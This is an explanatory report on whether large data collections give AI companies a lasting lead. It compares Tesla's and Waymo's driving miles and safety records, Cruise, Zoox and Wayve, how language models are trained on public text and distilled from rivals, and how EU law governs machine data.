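Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026. Tesla's total in early May was already about 37 times that. At 29 million miles a day, Tesla would have reached about 11.7 billion miles by the end of June, or 43 times Waymo's total. Tesla's 3.7 billion city miles, which are closer to what a robotaxi drives, are about 14 times Waymo's total.

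Tesla can also record people driving without FSD. It says owners in the United States drive more than 30 billion miles a year manually. A model that learns by imitation can train on this driving, so Tesla has more to choose from than the FSD miles alone.

Tesla's driverless total is much smaller but has grown fast. Its reported total was 380,000 unsupervised miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and 1 million in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). The later figures come from an article on Tesla's quarterly results (Su (苏), 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*), a short DoNews item on Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, and Kothari.

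| Date in 2026 | Total miles | Kind of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | about 7 billion | Tesla, supervised |
| Early May | 10.03 billion | Tesla, supervised |
| End of June | 271.3 million | Waymo, rider-only |
| July 22 | 380,000 | Tesla, unsupervised |
| September 3 | 1 million | Tesla, unsupervised |
| End of September | about 2 million | Tesla, unsupervised |
| October 18 | about 3.1 million | Tesla, robotaxi safety report |
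| December 2 | 10 million | Tesla, "autonomous" |

Tesla did not explain what the last figure covers. Kothari notes that it might include robotaxi trips with a human supervisor, or testing before the service opened. It could also consist entirely of driverless miles. Tesla's total roughly tripled in the 45 days before October 18, and tripling again in the next 45 days would bring it to between 9 and 10 million miles. That would require averaging more than a million miles a week, nearly twice Tesla's best week up to then.

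Tesla drove 558,000 miles in that best week, while Waymo averaged 3.90 million a week in the second quarter, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Waymo drove more miles a week in each of Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles than Tesla did in all its markets combined. Waymo was also still growing quickly, with almost a fifth of its rider-only miles since 2020 driven in that quarter.

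Musk declared that the race "was never a real contest" based on a chart that covered only Austin. In the week ending October 18, Tesla drove 438,000 miles there with no safety monitor aboard, 30 percent more than the week before. The chart's figure for Waymo was 406,000, its weekly average for April through June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. Lambert points out that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's average from the spring. Even so, Tesla had started in the city only 16 months earlier with about a dozen cars.

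### What a supervised mile is worth

Tesla's fleet is hard to match for finding rare situations. Something that happens once in 10 million miles would come up about three times a day for Tesla's FSD fleet, which drives 29 million miles a day, and about once every two and a half weeks for Waymo, which drives 3.90 million miles a week. A Tesla driver taking over also signals a possible mistake by FSD, and the recording shows what the driver did instead.

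But when a driver takes over, nobody finds out whether the software would have recovered. Drivers also choose when to use FSD. Someone who always turns it off in heavy rain or outside a crowded stadium removes those situations from the supervised miles, though the car may still record the manual driving. A car with no driver has to finish every trip, even when an exit is blocked or a police officer waves it into the wrong lane.

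Waymo calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit". It argues that neither billions of simulated miles nor millions of supervised ones can replace experience driving without a human backup, according to *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026). Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Waymo's sister company Google DeepMind, made a similar point in December 2025, when he said Tesla had nowhere near Waymo's volume of rider-only miles. Musk answered that Waymo "never really had a chance against Tesla" (Electrek, 2025). Each side has an interest in emphasizing the kind of mile it has more of.

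The difference between the two kinds of mile matters most for safety. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD engaged, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Tesla's figure measures the software and the supervising driver together, so it doesn't show how safe the software would be alone. If drivers prevent 90 percent of the major collisions the software would otherwise have, the software alone would have one every 530,000 miles, which is slightly worse than the average driver. If they prevent 99 percent, it would have one every 53,000 miles, about 12 times the average driver's rate.

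The comparison with the average driver has other problems. Carscoops points out that FSD covers most of its miles on highways, where crashes are less common. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman dismisses an earlier version of the report as "marketing puffery" and objects that its American average includes much older cars. Tesla considers the comparison between FSD and manually driven Teslas the most direct. That comparison accounts for the age of the cars, but not for drivers' choices about when to use the software.

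Rider-only miles provide clearer evidence. Waymo's cars had three crashes causing serious injury or death over the rider-only miles they had driven by June, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. These are Waymo's own calculations, but it publishes the crash data so that others can check them. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million rider-only miles through 2024, found that Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets. Its rate in Austin, however, was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

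Tesla hasn't driven enough without supervision for a similar test. The human rate in Waymo's areas is about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. A company with no such crashes would need to drive about 14 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower. Tesla's 3.1 million in October fell well short, and so would its 10 million in December.

Less serious crashes happen often enough to support firmer conclusions. According to DoNews, Tesla had reported no injuries by October 18, over a distance in which it estimated human drivers would have had nine injury crashes. If the report is complete, a gap that large is unlikely to be luck. Tesla's earlier record was less reassuring. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) says its robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in that period, with human monitors in the cars. That is about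 one every 57,000 miles, although federal rules require robotaxi companies to report minor contacts that ordinary drivers would never report to the police. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, uses federal reports to argue in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have since grown faster than their mileage.

### How Waymo explains its lead

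Waymo credits its sensors and maps as well as its experience. Besides lidar, its cars use radar, which tracks speed and works through heavy rain or fog, and cameras, which read signs and traffic lights. Each car has detailed maps of the fixed parts of a street before it arrives, which leaves its computer free to deal with a detour or a temporary stop sign. Waymo says the maps let it offer driverless rides in a new city from the first trip.

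Lidar and detailed maps can reduce the number of miles of driving data a company needs. A model that sees only camera images has to learn from examples how to judge a truck's distance, which lidar measures directly. A car without a detailed map has to work out an unusual junction when it gets there. Part of Tesla's large data collection may therefore make up for equipment it chose not to install. Each mile recorded by a Waymo car also contains information that a Tesla mile doesn't.

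Waymo has also driven tens of billions of miles in simulation, more than Tesla's fleet had covered with FSD by May. Simulators such as the Waymo World Model let it concentrate on dangerous situations and run each one many times. On the road, a separate safety system checks each path that the main software proposes and can block it.

That is a competitor's account, and Waymo would have to run part of its fleet without lidar to find out how much lidar contributed. Waymo's scaling study at least suggests that a modest amount of real driving can be very useful, since it used 5.6 million miles, less than a fifth of what Tesla's customers drive with FSD in a day.

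### Tesla's case for catching up

Tesla argues that Waymo's approach works but is expensive to expand. Tesla builds its own robotaxis, without lidar. Its Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and Su reports that Tesla's Texas factory has the capacity to build more than 125,000 of them a year. That is about 30 times Waymo's entire fleet. Tesla also had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of September, up 67 percent in a year. If the software became safe enough to drive without supervision, many of the subscribers' cars might need only an update to do so.

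CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* (2025) describes the tipping-point argument that a company can look far behind until its software is good enough and then overtake everyone. Tesla's growth since the summer gives the argument some support. Waymo passed 1 million rider-only miles in January 2023 and had just over 7 million by the end of that October. Tesla went from 1 million to 3 million in about six weeks, and if its December figure counts only driverless miles, it reached 10 million in three months.

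However, Tesla had the advantage of starting later. It could use better AI methods and chips than Waymo had in 2023, and it operated in places where passengers and officials had already seen driverless cars. Musk's forecasts also warrant caution. In July 2025 he expected autonomous rides to be available to about half the American population by the end of the year, but Tesla fell far short of that.

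Many older Teslas helped collect the company's driving data but may be unable to run the software built from it, because they have a previous generation of computer. In October, Tesla skipped a popular shareholder question about upgrading these cars, according to Lambert.

If Tesla entered many unfamiliar cities with little local preparation and had a crash rate as low as Waymo's, that would suggest its data gives it an advantage, since recordings from across the country should help most in new cities. Overtaking Waymo would be weaker evidence, because Tesla could also do that by building cheap cars in large numbers, which would help a company with good software even if it had a tenth of the recordings.

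### Sensors, money, caution and permits

The best way to hold data constant is to compare Tesla's robotaxis with its customers' cars, which draw on the same recordings. By the fall of 2026, only the robotaxis drove without supervision. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported signs that the whole Austin fleet had switched to unsupervised driving by August 20. The two services also differ in ways that more miles alone would not change. The robotaxis work in limited areas, and Tesla's staff can occasionally control them remotely, according to Dow. Responsibility differs too, because Tesla does not accept legal liability when a customer uses FSD.

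When a company removes the driver depends on how much risk it will accept as well as on its technology, so some of the delay reflects caution rather than a lack of ability. Tesla's service ran with safety monitors for most of its first year, and for a time Tesla moved the monitor into a car following behind. A company willing to take more risk could have reported driverless miles sooner with the same software.

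Permits explain part of the gap between Waymo and Tesla in California. Waymo documented more than 13 million test miles there before it received its commercial driverless permit, while Tesla had logged 562 since 2016, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). The billions of miles that Tesla customers drove with driver assistance could not replace official testing. Most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions. The Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 55 percent of all Waymo's rider-only miles, so a national comparison partly reflects that Tesla has not completed California's permit process.

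Austin allows a fairer comparison, since both companies face the same streets and state rules. By October, their weekly driverless mileage there was about equal. But if Tesla's Austin and national totals come from the same week, Austin accounted for 78 percent of Tesla's driverless miles, compared with about 10 percent of Waymo's in the second quarter. Waymo could have led in Austin by moving cars there from Phoenix, so weekly mileage depends on where a company sends its cars, not only on how well they drive.

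The funding gap between Tesla and Waymo is smaller than the gap between them and other companies. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026. Su reports that Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter, 69 percent more than a year earlier, and another $4.73 billion on factories, computing and other investments. Tesla's spending also covers ordinary cars and humanoid robots. Neither company's record shows how much a large data collection would help a company that couldn't afford years of losses.

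### Cruise had data and left

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is the closest test of that. By the fall of 2023 it had driven about 5 million driverless miles, compared with Waymo's 7 million. Cruise was a close second on this measure, which Waymo considers the most valuable, and years ahead of Tesla.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide.

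GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and moved Cruise's engineers to driver assistance for GM's own cars. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. It could still use Cruise's recordings for this work, but they did not help Cruise regain its permits or regulators' trust.

Cruise's software might have recognized that a person was under the car if it had had more driving experience, so the case doesn't show that data is unimportant. But the software still could not handle that situation after 5 million miles, and once it failed, the quality of the company's response mattered more than the amount of data it had collected. Waymo's 2 million extra miles also don't explain well why it has since driven more than 260 million miles while Cruise has driven none.

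### Entering later with less

Zoox, which Amazon bought in 2020, had no customer fleet like Tesla's, but in September 2025 it opened a free driverless service to the public in Las Vegas, with vehicles that have no steering wheel. Like Waymo, it had a wealthy parent company and uses lidar and radar as well as cameras. The launch is evidence that a newcomer can get a driverless car onto the road, but the service was too small to show that a newcomer can compete with Waymo across the country.

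Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, is a better test of whether a newcomer can manage with less data. Like Tesla, it trains a single large model to drive and does not depend on detailed maps. It sells its software to carmakers rather than making cars, and has collected recordings from its own test cars and from partners' vehicles, including supermarket delivery vans. Investors led by SoftBank invested more than $1 billion in it in May 2024, about a tenth of what GM spent on Cruise.

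Wayve trained its driving system mainly in Britain. After it began testing in the United States, it reported that about 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks, brought the system's performance there up to the British level. At 30 miles an hour, that is 15,000 miles, which Tesla's FSD fleet covers in less than a minute. If the result holds up, a newcomer does not have to repeat a leader's data collection in every country. But the tests had a safety driver, so matching British performance does not prove that the car can drive without one.

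Nissan plans to use Wayve's software in its driver-assistance system from fiscal year 2027, and Uber chose Wayve for a planned driverless trial in London. Both agreements came before Wayve had a public driverless service, so they show that customers are willing to choose a company with a small fleet, but not that the choice has succeeded. They also give Wayve a way to gather data from other companies' cars, as Momenta does in China.

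| Company | Driverless miles | Money | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million by June 2026 | $16 billion raised in February 2026 | About 4,000 robotaxis |
| Tesla | About 3.1 million by October 18, 2026 | $2.76 billion on all research in one quarter | More than 1,300 robotaxis, mostly in Texas and Florida |
| Cruise | About 5 million by fall 2023 | More than $10 billion from GM | Closed; GM ended funding in December 2024 |
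| Wayve | No public driverless service by the end of 2025 | More than $1 billion raised in May 2024 | Software for carmakers; London robotaxi trial planned |

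## How language models built on public text have competed

A company building a language model can download most of its first training set, while Wayve and Zoox had to record their own driving before they could train a self-driving system. If exclusive data protects a leader, rivals in language models should follow closely, and they do. Shared text is only one of the reasons, though, and the newest language models rely increasingly on data that their developers keep private.

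### From web pages to training text

The nonprofit Common Crawl automatically collects web pages by following links and stores them for anyone to download. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, an article based on visits to Chinese AI labs, describes this archive as every lab's starting point. The raw archive makes poor training material because it is full of menus, advertisements, spam and duplicate pages.

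FineWeb, a collection that the AI company Hugging Face published in 2024, is a well-documented example of how developers clean web crawls. Hugging Face started with 96 crawls. Its software skipped blocklisted sites, extracted each page's main text, kept pages that a classifier identified as English, and discarded those with signs of junk, such as many repeated lines.

To find near-copies, the software broke each page into overlapping runs of five words and reduced them to 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight. It treated two pages as copies if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. If s is the share of their distinct five-word runs that two pages have in common, the chance of catching them is

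1 − (1 − s^8)^14

The method catches about 92 percent of pairs that share 80 percent of their runs, but only 5 percent of pairs that share half. Removing more copies did not always produce better models. When Hugging Face removed copies across all the crawls at once, 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them performed barely better than models trained with the copies left in. Removing copies within each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. Further filtering reduced the 20 trillion tokens to 15 trillion.

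Developers then decide how much of each source to use. GPT-3's training mix was 60 percent filtered Common Crawl text and 3 percent Wikipedia. Because Wikipedia is much smaller, training went through it about three times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text. Choosing pages for quality also helps. Hugging Face used an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) to grade a sample of pages for educational value, then trained a classifier to grade the rest. A small model trained on the highest-graded pages scored 57 percent on a set of science questions, while one trained on ordinary FineWeb scored 46 percent.

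FineWeb gives a new language model developer 50 times as many tokens as OpenAI used for GPT-3, along with a tested method for preparing them. Robot developers have no public dataset on that scale.

The best open-weight models may still use a lot of private data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included a full account of its training data. Nathan Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists a few projects that do publish their data, including OLMo and Marin. NVIDIA publishes much of the data it uses for its Nemotron models.

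### How closely rivals follow

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he looked up its score on an index that combines many tests, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's release on November 4. By December 3, no open-weight model had done better, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

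The figure therefore depends on when it is measured, since it grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model comes out. It is counted from the closed model's public release, but Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The research group Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity, which Alexander Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch combines results from different tests by giving each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D. The expected score is

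1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all these values together, so it can compare two models that took different tests. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model on the cybersecurity version of this index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. Some models had taken only a few of the tests, so their scores are less certain.

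Other measurements vary with the tests and the period. The UK government's AI Security Institute also looked at cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 public and private tests.

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General index, average for early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
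| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Tests with public questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Tests with private questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months |

The larger gap on private questions suggests that some open-weight developers tune their models to well-known tests, so three months probably understates how far they lag. But even ten months is a short lead compared with self-driving, where Waymo opened its public driverless service more than five years before Tesla removed its first safety monitors.

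A rival can also win customers without catching up. Mozilla found that closed models held the top four places on one general index on September 1, 2026, and open models held the next four. The best open model trailed by three points and cost 60 percent as much.

### Why the short gap does not prove that public data caused it

Public text lets developers enter the market, but access to it doesn't explain which of them do well. Any university can download the FineWeb dataset, yet only a handful of developers are within a few months of the leaders.

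Computing power explains more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and argues that this is the main factor in who can compete at the frontier. But by Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's general index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, a difference within the margin of error. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but an error of two or three times would still leave a large difference in computation to explain.

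Some of the saving comes from copying methods. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, other labs learned that the approach worked, and several had their own versions within months. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, even though little about it was public. Epoch AI doubts that copying alone can offset a tenfold gap in computing, because leaders also copy from followers and a follower still needs months to train its model.

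Published methods also help physical AI companies. Waymo, NVIDIA and Generalist have all described what they learned about training on large collections of recordings, and a newcomer can use those lessons without access to the recordings themselves.

### The dispute over distillation

Language-model developers can also distill a competitor's model by sending it many questions and training their own model on the reasoning and answers it returns. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

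Training a model on another model's reasoning can improve it much more than training on answers alone. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open-weight model solved under 1 percent of a set of school mathematics problems before further training, 3 percent after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on the reasoning of three commercial models. The difference was smaller on a harder set, where the model solved 11 percent after training on answers alone and 12 to 16 percent after training on the reasoning. Part of the gain on the easier problems may have come simply from the model learning to work through a problem before answering.

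In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter, breaks down the total:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
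| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and using tools |

Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is small compared with the trillions used in pretraining (the first stage, on general text), but large for post-training, which teaches a model particular skills. Lambert, who worked on the open model OLMo 3, says that model's comparable dataset had 20 billion tokens. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have made much difference.

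American officials attribute far more to distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say it greatly shortens their work. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and listed engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes.

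The strongest technical argument against the officials' view is that a rival's outputs can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting a score for each attempt. The model has to learn from its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, says distilled data mostly provides a starting point and the big gains come from reinforcement learning. Lambert agrees in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, and adds that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out too soon after Claude Fable 5 to have learned much from it.

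Both sides have interests at stake. Anthropic sells the models that its rivals copy, while Lambert builds open models and Zyphra uses distillation itself. No one has published a fair test, which would train the same model at full scale with and without a competitor's outputs. Epoch AI reviews smaller comparisons and guesses that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold but not tenfold. If so, distillation explains a large part of the short gap, but not all of it.

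tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that today's gap also can't predict what would happen if the leaders slowed down. A follower that depends on distillation would run short of better models to learn from, while one that depends on its own data and researchers could keep going and overtake them.

### The part of the data that is no longer public

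In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and co-authors at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human writing was about 300 trillion tokens. They forecast that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing as before.

Training sets kept growing for a while. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, 120 times as many as GPT-3. Alibaba's earlier models had extracted some of that text from PDF files and written some of it themselves. Today's biggest models still use tens of trillions of tokens, so developers have not exhausted the stock of text that Villalobos and co-authors estimated. They have instead found other ways to improve their models. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.3 therefore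 became the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity without the help of more web text.

Fresh web text has also become harder to get. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, studied the sites behind C4, an older public collection made from Common Crawl. Within about a year, sites had told AI crawlers not to collect roughly 5 percent of C4's text, and more than 28 percent of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Crawlers can ignore these instructions, but a company that follows them loses some of the best new writing. Old crawls can still be downloaded, so an entrant is at the greatest disadvantage on news and other subjects where text goes out of date quickly.

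Some owners of text now charge for access they used to give away. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, around $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. The settlement covered past copying and did not license future training. Large companies can afford these sums more easily than start-ups, so licensing tends to protect the leading companies even when the seller will deal with anyone.

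Developers also pay people to write material that the web lacks. American suppliers such as Surge and Mercor hire programmers, consultants and other professionals to produce and grade examples, then sell the results to OpenAI, Anthropic and others for millions of dollars. Interconnected reports that China has no comparable industry and that one Chinese lab found local suppliers' data too poor to use. It argues that independent Chinese labs turn to distillation because of this shortage, while labs inside companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance can use records from their parent companies' other businesses. If that is right, much of this distillation is evidence that private data matters.

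The advantage may not last. Interconnected describes data supply as a low-margin business that is easy to enter, and predicts that Chinese suppliers will appear once labs want to pay for them. Many suppliers of robot recordings are also in low-margin businesses that are easy to enter.

Practice environments for reinforcement learning are another private input. For a coding model, an environment might contain a program with a bug and tests that pass only when the model has fixed it. The developer can run the exercise thousands of times and reward the attempts that work. Lambert says finding good prompts, especially ones with carefully designed environments, is often the hardest part of the work. Developers can also buy environments, and tilmanr and Schaeffer list purchased ones among the American sources of Chinese models' abilities.

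Records of users' conversations are harder to buy. They show what people ask for, where the model fails and which answers people accept. A company with more users gets more of these records, as in the economists' data feedback loop. In an early example from 2025, the code editor Cursor repeatedly retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on whether people accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28 percent more often.

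That is a small model doing a narrow job with a clear signal of success. Conversations give a less clear signal, since a user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. Still, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. Companies that release open-weight models often can't collect this feedback, because anyone can run the models on their own computers without sending anything back. Tesla, by contrast, keeps receiving recordings from its cars after it sells them.

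### Copying a chatbot and copying a car

A customer with an ordinary chatbot account can collect complete examples for training another model, because the questions and answers are both text. A driving system, by contrast, turns camera images and other sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration inside the car, so an outsider sees only how the car moves. To learn from that movement, a rival needs a matching record of what was around the car at each moment.

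It can make such a record by buying the cars. If a company fitted its own cameras to 100 Teslas and drove each with Full Self-Driving on for ten hours a day, it would record 365,000 hours in a year, or about 11 million miles at 30 miles an hour. At the test-fleet rate of $47.50 an hour, that would cost around $17 million. A well-funded start-up could pay this but would have little reason to, because each car would need a person behind the wheel anyway, and recording that person driving carefully would produce training data at least as good for no more money.

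Language models differ here because learning from a teacher model costs far less than learning from a person, a saving that copying a car on the road does not offer. The Zyphra developer suspects that Chinese labs distill mainly because it is "vastly cheaper" than organizing human experts and gives much of the same quality.

A company imitating a chatbot can also choose what to ask it. If the company's own model is weak at tax law, it can request 10,000 worked tax problems and have them the same day. A company imitating a car's driving has to wait for each situation to come up or stage it on a test track. Something that happens once in 10 million miles would appear about once in a year of driving those 100 Teslas, and one example wouldn't show how the system handles variations. Driving is therefore hardest to imitate in rare situations, which are also where a large fleet has its best claim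 to an advantage.

Filming other companies' robotaxis from the street would be cheaper, and Waymo's models did learn from the movements of other road users. But the footage wouldn't include the robotaxi's own sensor data, so it may not show whether the car slowed for a child behind a parked van or for no reason.

These obstacles disappear if a company lets outsiders run its model. Anyone who downloads NVIDIA's Alpamayo can distill it using whatever scenes they choose, including rare ones. If a robot company ran its model on remote servers, receiving customers' camera images and returning motor commands, a rival could distill it much as it could a chatbot. The rival would still need suitable images, since a model may plan badly with cameras unlike those it trained with. Tesla and Waymo avoid the problem by selling cars and rides instead of access to their models.

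Being hard to copy gives a maker of robot hands much less protection. People still handle most objects better than robots do, and recordings of people at work sell in China for as little as $14 an hour. A new company would learn more from a person folding shirts than from a competitor's robot doing it, so the competitor gains little by keeping its robot's commands secret. Secrecy could matter more if robots become better than people at some jobs, or if the commands contain information that video of people lacks, such as how hard to grip with a particular robot hand.

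Physical machines also practice more slowly than language models. A developer can copy a coding environment 10,000 times and reset each copy in seconds, but each extra robot costs money, and someone has to reset the scene after a failed attempt, for example by putting back a dropped cup. A language-model company that has fallen behind can therefore make up for missing practice by spending more on computing. A robot company can do this only for tasks that simulators reproduce well, and a driving company still has to wait for results from real traffic to check whether its simulator was right.

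## Competition, access and the law on machine data

A rival that can't learn much from watching a competitor's cars or robots may try to get the recordings. The European Union gives owners of connected machines a right to pass on some of the machines' data, even to the manufacturer's competitors. China and the United States have no general right of this kind.

### How a data owner could harm competition

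It is legal to own the largest collection of recordings. Competition law matters when a dominant company uses its data to exclude rivals.

A rival would find it hard to challenge a simple refusal to share data. Under the EU's *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a dominant company normally has to share something it built only if rivals can't compete without it. In February 2025, the EU's top court relaxed this test for platforms built for other companies to use, in a case about a charging app that Google had kept off Android Auto. Carmakers collect recordings mainly for themselves, so the *Bronner* test would probably still apply. American law is even less favorable to rivals, because companies generally have no duty to help their competitors.

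Robot recordings would rarely pass the *Bronner* test, because video of people at work sells for as little as $14 an hour. The case would be stronger for recordings of rare crashes and near-crashes.

Exclusive contracts can do more harm. Suppose one software supplier persuaded the ten largest car groups to share recordings with nobody else. A newcomer could offer equally good software at the same price and still have few customer cars to learn from. Robot manufacturers often obtain data rights through standard contract terms. *The Robot Is Not the Problem*, a paper from the American think tank Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, reports that many service agreements let the manufacturer train on whatever its robots record at the customer's site. The manufacturer can therefore use recordings from a crawler that inspects pipelines in West Texas to improve the crawlers working in Alberta,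 and the Texas customer has no say by default.

A company can also buy a competitor for its data. Under the scaling law, merging two equal collections cuts the error by 7 percent if α is 0.1 and by 19 percent if α is 0.3. A regulator would have to weigh that improvement against the loss of a competitor or an independent seller of recordings. It could also approve the deal with conditions. When Google bought Fitbit, the European Commission made Google promise not to use health data from Europeans' Fitbit devices for advertising for at least ten years.

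Finally, a company can favor its own services. A carmaker that also sells insurance or repairs could give its own staff complete recordings immediately and send competitors late or partial ones.

### What private control protects

A company has less reason to pay for recordings if its rivals can get them for the cost of copying. This matters most for teleoperation and least for customers' cars, which collect recordings at little extra cost.

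Sharing also creates privacy risks, because someone could leak or misuse each new copy of a street or kitchen video. The think tank says General Motors sent details of individual trips, including hard braking and late-night driving, to data brokers, who sold them to insurers. Some drivers found out only when their premiums rose. Robots at ports and electrical substations record equipment layouts and staff routines, so their data can also be a security risk.

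Private control of data can also make it clearer who is responsible for safety. A company that collects its own data knows how it calibrated the cameras and can trace a failure back to bad recordings. With pooled data, the developer and the contributor might blame each other. This is a better argument for documenting shared data carefully than for keeping data secret, because the developer still decides what to train on and when the car is ready.

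### What the EU Data Act covers

The EU's Data Act has applied since September 12, 2025. It covers connected products, meaning machines that record data about their use or surroundings and can transmit it, such as cars and industrial robots. The text on EUR-Lex defines the user as the person or business that owns, rents or leases the product, or receives a digital service linked to it. The data holder is the company with the right or duty to use the data and make it available, usually the manufacturer.

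The holder must give the user any data the holder can obtain without disproportionate effort, free of charge and in the same quality as its own copy. It must also send the data to a third party if the user asks. The holder may use non-personal data only under a contract with the user, so a large fleet owner can bargain over training rights, much as Jones and Tonetti proposed for Tesla's drivers.

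These rights cover raw data and data that the holder has processed only enough to make it usable. They exclude derived data, meaning new information that the holder has produced through further investment, such as with a complex algorithm. The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) applies the distinction to cars:

| Data from a car | Can the user claim it? | Value to a rival developer |
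|---|---|---|
| Images and lidar readings straight from the sensors | Yes | Show what was around the car |
| Steering angle, speed, acceleration and brake pressure | Yes | Show how the car moved |
| Whether driver assistance was on | Yes | Separates human driving from the software's |
| Detected objects, predicted paths and risk assessments | No | Would save work on labeling |
| Lane-keeping and emergency-braking commands | No | Would show the software's decisions directly |
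| Data that the car deletes immediately after processing | No | None, because nobody keeps it |

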